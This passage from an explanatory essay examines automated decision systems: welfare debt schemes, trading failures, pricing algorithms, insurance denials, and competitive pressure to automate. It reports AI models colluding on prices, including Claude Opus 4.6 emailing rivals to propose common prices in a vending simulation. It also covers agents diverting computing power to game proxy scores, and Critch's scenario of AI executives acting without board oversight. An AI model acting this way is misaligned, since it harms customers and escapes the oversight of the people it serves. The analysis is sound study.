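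Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, 22 months after it started. By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

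In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped select the families harmed by a rule that officials and judges enforced. The tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, often in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years, if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax office reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, of which the allowance covered €8,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their own €2,000, they had to repay all €8,000, even if the child had attended every day. Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

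The tax office and the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, both read the law as requiring this. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. The harshness came partly from the statute and partly from how officials and judges had interpreted it. Politicians had also demanded tougher action after a fraud scandal in 2013, when the press revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch allowances.

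The algorithm had a narrower role. From 2013 the tax office used a *risk classification model*, software that learned from past cases to score each application for the likelihood of error. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications, but the model didn't calculate debts or decide whether parents had to repay. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Staff usually couldn't see why an application had scored highly, which made it harder for them to question the model.

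An anti-fraud team, not the model, selected many of the first known victims. In 2014 the team suspected one childminding agency and stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. Earlier that year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they ignored her. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions, a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, but it was still processing claims in 2025.

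If the tax office had never used the model, it would probably have investigated fewer parents with foreign nationality, but the parents it did investigate would still have faced the same demands. If it had kept the model but reduced allowances in proportion, discrimination would have continued, but far fewer families would have been ruined. The repayment rule explains most of the financial harm, and the model helps explain who suffered it. Human review did little to protect parents because the reviewers applied the same rule.

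### Cases from 2025

Australia's Ombudsman reported another automated error in August 2025. A 2022 change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who didn't meet their obligations. The software's original rule had been lawful, but the government didn't update it after the change, and the software automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The responsible department took about ten months to pause the cancellations after it learned of the problem. Clerks might have missed the change in the law too, but each would have had to make the mistake separately.

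In Britain, the tax authority stopped the child benefit of about 23,500 families in 2025 because border records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete. Some families had flown out from Belfast and returned through Dublin, so the British data showed no return. During the pilot, the authority had also checked such cases against payroll records, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. The check would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. After newspapers reported the mistake in the autumn, the authority apologised and restored the check within weeks. As in Robodebt, officials had removed a check to handle more cases. They corrected the mistake much sooner than in Robodebt, perhaps because they could restore the check without admitting that the whole scheme was unlawful.

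A British review by the disability expert Liz Sayce, published in November 2025, described the opposite problem. Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after a disabled person, and they lose all of it in any week when they earn more than a set limit. The welfare department received automatic alerts when carers seemed to have earned too much, but for years it had enough staff to examine only about half of them. Some carers kept receiving money they weren't entitled to, and years later were told to repay thousands of pounds. The review also found that the department's guidance had made it too hard for carers with irregular pay to have their earnings averaged, which could have kept them under the limit. The government expected to cancel or reduce the debts of about 26,000 carers. Acting on the alerts sooner would have kept many of these debts small, and averaging would have prevented some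 of them, although it had created false debts in Australia.

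## Firms and markets that act at machine speed

The Australian government spent more than four years collecting A$750 million that welfare recipients didn't owe. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost the firm more than US$460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff stopped the software that morning because the firm was losing its own money. Companies whose software sets rents or refuses insurance claims can gain from its errors, and they have been much slower to change their practices, although the cases differ in other ways too.

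### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An older function in the program, called Power Peg, had used a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

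The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what happened next, and this timeline comes from its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | Automatic emails begin to report the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before trading opens, and nobody acts on them |
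| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens, the eighth server sends orders without stopping, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians search for the fault while the system keeps trading; they remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then start running Power Peg too |
| About 45 minutes after opening | Knight stops the orders |

The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 90,000 a minute. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average pace, the trades would have passed that limit in less than a second. Staff relied on a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits.

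The SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation. Such a check adds little friction, because it slows each change to the software but not the millions of orders. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

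Knight bore most of the loss. It needed $400 million from outside investors within a week, and it merged with a competitor the next year. Some other traders got worse prices that morning, and some got better ones. Fourteen months later, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators blamed a program that, unlike Knight's faulty software, was working as its owner had designed it. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

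At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a proxy for the number of willing buyers, but it stopped tracking them when high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 in this way, such a program sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even if no new buyer has arrived.

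The same company had earlier sold as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for this one.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders reacted to prices during the crash as they had before it. The firms that normally buy from sellers and resell soon afterwards never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. On this evidence, a very large order could have been enough to cause a crash while everyone else behaved as usual.

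Other researchers dispute parts of the official account. One study found that half of the program's orders specified a price, so its selling may have depended on price more than the report suggests. In 2015 the US government charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including some shortly before the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains unclear.

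### Do trading halts calm markets?

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. Before matching orders, the exchange's software checked whether such a chain would move the price by more than six index points. If so, it stopped trading but still let people submit, change or cancel orders. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning.

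An exchange can call a halt of this kind before anyone knows what went wrong. The exchange stopped trading first, whereas Knight kept trading while its technicians looked for the cause of its problem.

E-mini prices stabilised after the pause and had almost recovered by 3:08 p.m. Individual shares kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them. One case isn't enough to establish that the pause caused the recovery, since prices might have stopped falling without it. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

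The prospect of a halt can also make traders rush to sell before the market closes, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January the index hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. Three days later the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator abandoned the rule that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen et al., 2024) uses a model to show that the prospect of a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile as they approach the limit.

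Trading halts worked better in the United States. In March 2020, falls of 7 per cent halted the whole share market on four days, and prices never reached the next limit, at 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, which gave sellers a strong reason to hurry after the first halt. Halts with well-spaced limits therefore seem useful when buyers are briefly missing, but they can't do much when many people have good reason to sell.

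### Programs that learned not to undercut each other

Speed made trading mistakes larger. Pricing software can also pursue a firm's objective in a way that would normally require an illegal agreement.

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms set prices over and over again, each with its own learning program. The program knew the prices both firms had charged in the last round and its own profit. For each combination of last prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each of 15 possible new prices. After every round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

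new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the programs chose many prices at random, and then they experimented less and less. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

In the main example, each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per round, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each firm. The programs earned roughly 0.32 each on average, about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. With four firms, they got 56 per cent of the way.

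To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. The undercutter usually lost more in this short price war than it had gained by undercutting. So the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is also how human cartels keep their members from cutting prices.

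The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 97 years to get through that many, and its costs and competitors would have changed by then. It could train the program in a simulation first, but the program might not keep the high prices it learned there when it faced a different competitor.

### Petrol stations and language models

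Stephanie Assad and three co-authors looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose by about 28 per cent when both seemed to have adopted the software, but did not change when only one had. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit programs that slowly learned to avoid price wars.

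Stations that adopt such software may differ from others in ways that also raise margins. The researchers tried to allow for this by using the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which an individual station doesn't control. They could not see inside the software, so how it kept margins high is still a guess.

Language models can reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The models read the recent prices and profits and wrote plans for themselves. Within 300 rounds they were charging more than competing firms would. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually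 increases sales.

Some models have explicitly proposed an agreement. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines. The company instructed each model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors to suggest common prices, and they agreed. This was a game with an unusually blunt instruction, so it isn't evidence of how often models would do this in a real business. An investigator could read emails like these, whereas Calvano's programs left only prices as a record.

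American competition law mainly forbids agreements, so it may not apply when two firms each buy a pricing program that learns by itself to punish undercutting. Customers then pay cartel prices even though the firms never agreed to anything.

### The RealPage cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a 2022 ProPublica investigation, legal experts warned that the software could produce cartel-like behaviour. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers late that year, and the federal government sued RealPage in August 2024.

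The government's case rested more on shared information than on independent learning. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Justice Department alleges that competing landlords supplied private data on their leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. It also alleges that rules called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings RealPage organised.

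RealPage settled with the government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*, 2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at the time (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

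In October 2026 a court in Tennessee also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented homes priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), noted in July that the defendants denied wrongdoing and that the court had not decided who was right. The settlements therefore contain no finding that RealPage or the landlords fixed rents.

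The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the cost to renters at about $25 a month for each affected home. In December 2024, White House economists put it at about $70, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. If the higher estimate is right, the $360 million is less than a tenth of one year's harm. But Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using the software cut rents faster in a downturn, so some of its effect may have come from better pricing rather than coordination.

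### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had automated some of this work. Its system compared the code for a test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If that pairing was not on an approved list, the system put the claim in a batch for denial, and a doctor signed off on the batch without opening the patients' files.

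Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing them for five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the same two months.

Cigna called the story misleading, saying that the system used simple sorting and not AI, covered inexpensive tests, and worked only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. This defence has some merit, because a doctor who reads each file will seldom change the outcome if the list of codes is right. But without that reading, an error in the list affects every claim it covers, and the doctor's signature suggests a check that didn't take place.

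The reporters also found that in 2014 Cigna had considered adding another test to the system. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year, save $2.4 million, and face appeals from only 5 per cent of the patients. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $350 each, five patients appeal, and all five win. The insurer pays $1,750 and keeps the other $33,250, which its accounts show as a saving.

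Cigna members sued the company in a California federal court in July 2023, alleging that software made decisions their policies had promised a medical director would make. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. Judges assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna had treated its members.

Families of patients have brought a similar case against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long elderly patients will need nursing care. They allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of members appealed. Even if both figures are right, they don't give the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the software doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota let the families'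 contract claims continue.

### Who loses, and how soon anyone stops it

| | Knight Capital | RealPage | Cigna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the harm | About $10 million a minute, on average | Estimates of $25 to $70 a month for each home | More than 300,000 denials in two months, an unknown share of them wrong |
| Who noticed | Knight's senior staff, at the opening | Journalists, then renters' lawyers | Patients and journalists |
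| What stopped it | Knight's own staff | Settlements with the government and renters | The March 2025 ruling stopped nothing |
| Who bore the loss | Knight's owners | Renters, if the allegations are true | Patients with wrongly denied claims |
| Time to correction | 45 minutes | About three years from the first lawsuits to the federal settlement | At least two years after publication |

Correction was far slower where outsiders bore the loss, but the table isn't enough to prove that this was the reason. Nobody at Knight wanted the 4 million trades, whereas RealPage and Cigna defend their systems as useful, and a court needs time to hear both sides. A share price also changes within seconds, while nobody can observe the rent that a more competitive market would have set.

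Two other cases help to separate these explanations. The property company Zillow used software to value houses that it bought and resold. In 2021 it overpaid, wrote off $304 million and closed that business. Like Knight, it was losing its own money, but it took months to stop because houses take months to sell. Wells Fargo's false accounts also eventually cost the bank's owners money, yet the bank took many years to drop its sales goals.

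Outsiders sometimes get a quick remedy too. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the trades of people who had sold shares at absurd prices that same evening, because they already had the power to cancel obvious errors. Britain's tax authority restored its payroll check within weeks of the newspaper reports, although the families had borne the loss. The speed of a remedy therefore seems to depend less on who bears the loss in the end than on whether the people who can stop a system soon feel a loss, or pressure from others. Renters and patients are poorly placed to apply that pressure, because a renter doesn't know what the neighbours' landlords entered into the software, and a patient with a $350 bill may pay it without disputing it.

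## How far AI has sped institutions up, and what pushes it further

By the middle of 2026, about one American firm in five used AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed reported that a government working paper put it at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used it around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

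Growth in AI use is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and it then began to ask about any business function, so the newer figures aren't comparable with the older ones (Federal Reserve 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that, under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. None of these surveys measures how much faster AI makes firms, since a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as an insurer that automates its claims.

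Governments have adopted AI too. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried an AI assistant for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of the same product and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

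### A software company that doubled its output

AI has probably sped up software companies the most. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company accepts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

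| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed and commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached 2.09 times its earlier output. Some of this rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which excludes changes that affected all developers in the same month. Developers don't seem to have raised the figure by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the study couldn't measure how useful the extra code was.

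The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company kept up mainly by letting AI review more of the code, and later by approving some changes automatically. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly fall, though it might still decline in ways that take longer to notice. The target counted only accepted pull requests, so it didn't reflect that people were checking less of the code.

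This company was an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on spending, and its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer within nine months. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the code but by only 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

AI can increase coding much more than it increases the release of finished software. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

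### Why a whole process speeds up less than its parts

A release needs more than code, since somebody has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967, and his reasoning gives a simple formula:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on steps AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes them. Suppose the benefits office spends 100 minutes on each case, and software does 60 minutes of that work 20 times faster. That work now takes 3 minutes and the rest still takes 40, so a case takes 43 minutes and the office is only about 2.3 times as fast. Even if the software were instant, the office would be only 2.5 times as fast.

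| Share of the process made 20 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 10.3 |
| 100% | 20 |

Removing a human step speeds up a process most when few other human steps remain. Suppose the clerk's telephone call to an employer takes 10 minutes of the old 100-minute process. Dropping the call would make the office 11 per cent faster. Once software does 60 per cent of the work, dropping it would make the office 30 per cent faster. If software does everything except the call, each case takes 14.5 minutes, and dropping the call would make the office more than three times as fast. The call still takes 10 minutes and catches as many errors as before, but a manager who wants speed has a much stronger reason to drop it.

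The formula also fits the study of software releases. If coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time needed to produce a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase in coding activity the economists found, 180 per cent.

In practice, the other steps may also change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar ones written without it. An organisation can also redesign its work so that fewer steps wait for each other, but this may require more coordination.

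### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI fully. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared its adoption with that of electricity. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1890s, but most didn't gain much from them until the 1920s. Owners first had to stop arranging machines around a central steam engine, then redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

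Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on habits, laws and trust, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They therefore expect that people will have time to adapt and will control AI with familiar methods such as audits and safety rules. If they are right, much of what slows institutions down will remain for a long time.

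The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied later that year that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because workers use it without waiting for their employers. Allen's figures give this some support. About 41 per cent of Americans said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, while only 18 per cent of firms said they used AI. But a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot still needs her supervisor's signature, so widespread personal use doesn't prove that institutions have sped up much.

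Another reply is that electric motors needed new factories, while an AI system that could do a whole office job might need little more than a login. In a joint article in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything. They also agreed that a system that could do so, if it came soon, would not behave like a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will reach that level.

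Evidence from the company whose output doubled supports both sides. Its developers needed about nine months of practice to double their output, and they gained little when working on old code. But AI went from writing almost none of the company's pull requests to writing about 90 per cent within roughly a year.

Checks can disappear quickly even when adoption is slow. Managers may need years to redesign an office, but they can drop a routine check, such as a phone call, in a day. Australia's Department of Human Services stopped asking employers for pay records a year before the full Robodebt software was ready.

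### Critch's production web

If an AI assistant saves doctors time, a medical practice could let each doctor spend longer with patients, or it could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, uses this example to argue that market incentives, not technology, will determine which happens.

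*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes where such incentives might lead. In his story, companies buy software to advise their managers and then let it do the managing. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and robots replace most of their remaining workers. Their products are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that customers have suffered. This "production web" eventually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

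Critch told the story in several versions, with software replacing managers first in some and engineers first in others. In one version the automated companies stop using banks, and in another the banks automate too. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever removes the next delay. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will probably get there no matter who leads. He concluded that making each AI system safe might not be enough, and that society would also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

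Paul Christiano, who had made the forecast about easily measured goals, questioned this in the discussion below the post. He argued that competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why their owners stop benefiting. An AI chief executive that did what its owners wanted could run the company just as efficiently and spend the profits on them. People who cared about human welfare could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of their resources and invest the rest. Rivals that spent nothing on people would gain only a tiny advantage. If companies ruin their owners anyway, Christiano thought, their AI systems must be misaligned, and the best remedy is to fix them.

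Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the time human oversight takes. He imagined an AI chief executive that meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will then suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop together, and competition law might not let them. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system serves its owners only while they can check it.

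Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch seems to depend on whether protecting people takes money or time. Suppose a ruthless company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a year. A rival that spends 1 per cent of its profits on human welfare grows by 9.9 per cent a year, and after fifty years it is only about 4 per cent smaller. But if regular board meetings cut the rival's growth to 5 per cent, it would end up a tenth of the ruthless company's size. Christiano's argument is convincing if protecting people takes only a small share of profits, but Critch's is convincing if it slows the company this much. So it matters a great deal whether companies can check their AI systems without waiting long for the result.

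Critch also argued that small errors can add up. He pointed out that if each of a million steps preserves 99.99 per cent of what people want, almost nothing is left at the end. This is true if every error makes the next one worse, but not if the errors are separate or somebody corrects them along the way.

Competition doesn't always favour the least careful company. In a 2020 study, Will Hunt found that the aviation industry had been slow and cautious about using AI in safety-critical systems, partly because regulators are strict and crashes harm the whole industry. That caution may not extend to corporate governance, because a board that stops holding meetings is much less visible to customers and regulators than a plane crash.

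### The AI layoff trap

Competition might also push companies to automate more than is good for them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. When a company replaces a worker, it keeps all the savings. The worker then has less to spend, but most of the lost sales fall on other companies.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI system that does the same job costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70 a day. The worker soon makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay, perhaps in another job, which leaves his income $70 a day lower. He used to spend half of his income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 a day in sales. If seven companies share those sales equally, the one that replaced him loses only $5 a day.

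The easiest jobs to automate come first, and each further one costs more to set up. In this example, the set-up cost is $1 a day for each per cent of jobs that the company has already automated. The company stops when the next job would cost more to set up than it would gain:

what one company chooses = (s − ℓ/N) / k

what is best for all the companies together = (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving ($70), ℓ is the industry's lost sales ($35), N is the number of companies, and k is the set-up cost of the last job if a company automates everything ($100).

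| Number of companies | Lost sales that each company bears per job | Share of jobs each company automates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% |
| 7 | $5 | 65% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | About 70% |

The companies would all earn the most if each automated 35 per cent of its jobs. With seven companies, each automates 65 per cent, which leaves both owners and workers worse off. Every company may understand this, but it would lose money by holding back alone.

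The set-up cost is a kind of friction, and reducing it can make the problem worse. If it fell by a fifth, the gap between what the seven companies chose and what was best for them would grow from 30 to 37.5 percentage points. The problem is clearest if AI costs $70 a day instead of $30 and set-up is free. Replacing a worker then saves $30 but costs the industry $35 in sales. Each company would still replace all its workers, because it bears only $5 of the loss for each job, and all seven would end up poorer than if none had automated.

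Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that a universal basic income would help people in this situation but would not change any company's reason to automate, while a tax on each automated job would. In the first example, the right tax is $30 a day, the loss each replacement causes the other six companies. But if only one country introduced the tax, companies might automate abroad instead.

The basic model has one industry with fixed wages and identical companies, which each make one decision at the same time. It assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relaxed several of these assumptions and found that the problem became smaller but usually did not disappear. The most important assumption is that workers who lose their jobs don't fully recover their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and companies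 would automate too little.

Half of a worker's income is also a lot to spend on one industry. A car worker spends much less than that on cars, so most of the lost sales would be spread across other industries. Governments and central banks can often make up for a general fall in spending, though perhaps not a very large one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers to make the effect easy to see. Their model is best understood as a warning about incentives. It also suggests that companies could remove the workers who might refuse improper orders, even when doing so isn't in the companies' shared interest.

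### When prices discipline AI agents

Market prices can also push the other way. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes companies that give computing power to AI agents but can't fully control how the agents use it. An agent pursues both the company's profit and a proxy, such as its score on a test, so it may divert some computing power from useful work to raising its score, much as employees at Wells Fargo opened false accounts to meet their sales goals.

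If many agents divert computing power from real work, companies produce less and want fewer workers. Wages fall, which makes it more profitable to use the remaining computing power for real work. This gives the agents, which care about profit, a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

Diverted computing power can also do harm outside the company. In the model, as agents divert more of it, they raise the risk of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less rewarding compared with raising the score, so agents divert even more.

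These two effects can lead the same economy to very different results. In one of Pinter's examples, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 per cent of their computing power or about 87 per cent. Under his formula, the probability of a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output is about 14 per cent in the first case and about 99 per cent in the second. Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible, not to make a prediction. When he asked several AI models to suggest realistic numbers, their central estimates led to only one result, with little diversion. He treats this as a rough exercise, and AI models are hardly neutral judges of how far companies can trust AI agents.

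Companies in the model also tend to buy too much AI, because each one ignores the risk it creates for the others. This can reverse if there are two industries, because buying more AI in one can make the other's products scarcer and more valuable, which gives the agents there a stronger reason to do useful work.

The model depends on agents caring about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices. The model also assumes that owners know what their agents want but can't force them to do useful work, although one version lets owners pay for better checks. Finally, it assumes that a fixed number of people work alongside AI, with wages low enough to keep them all employed. In the AI layoff trap, by contrast, AI takes over workers' jobs. If AI mostly replaced people, companies would gain less from lower wages, and price discipline would probably be weaker.

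### Does rivalry between states work the same way?

In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Something similar has happened with company taxes, where the average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in the early 2020s. But governments can sometimes limit a race that harms them all, at least for a while. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, although the United States has since won exemptions for its own companies.

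States may find it easier than companies to slow down because fewer of them matter. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion of Critch's post, pointed out that a handful of governments have enough wealth and military power to force a slowdown. He thought that reliable AI advisers would warn their leaders if the race was likely to kill them. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. The layoff model offers some support for Shulman. In it, companies automate less when there are two of them than when there are seven, because each bears more of the harm.

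But states don't compete only for profit. A government may accept a loss if its rival loses more, and no court can make either of them keep a promise. Inspecting a rival's software is also much harder than counting its missiles.

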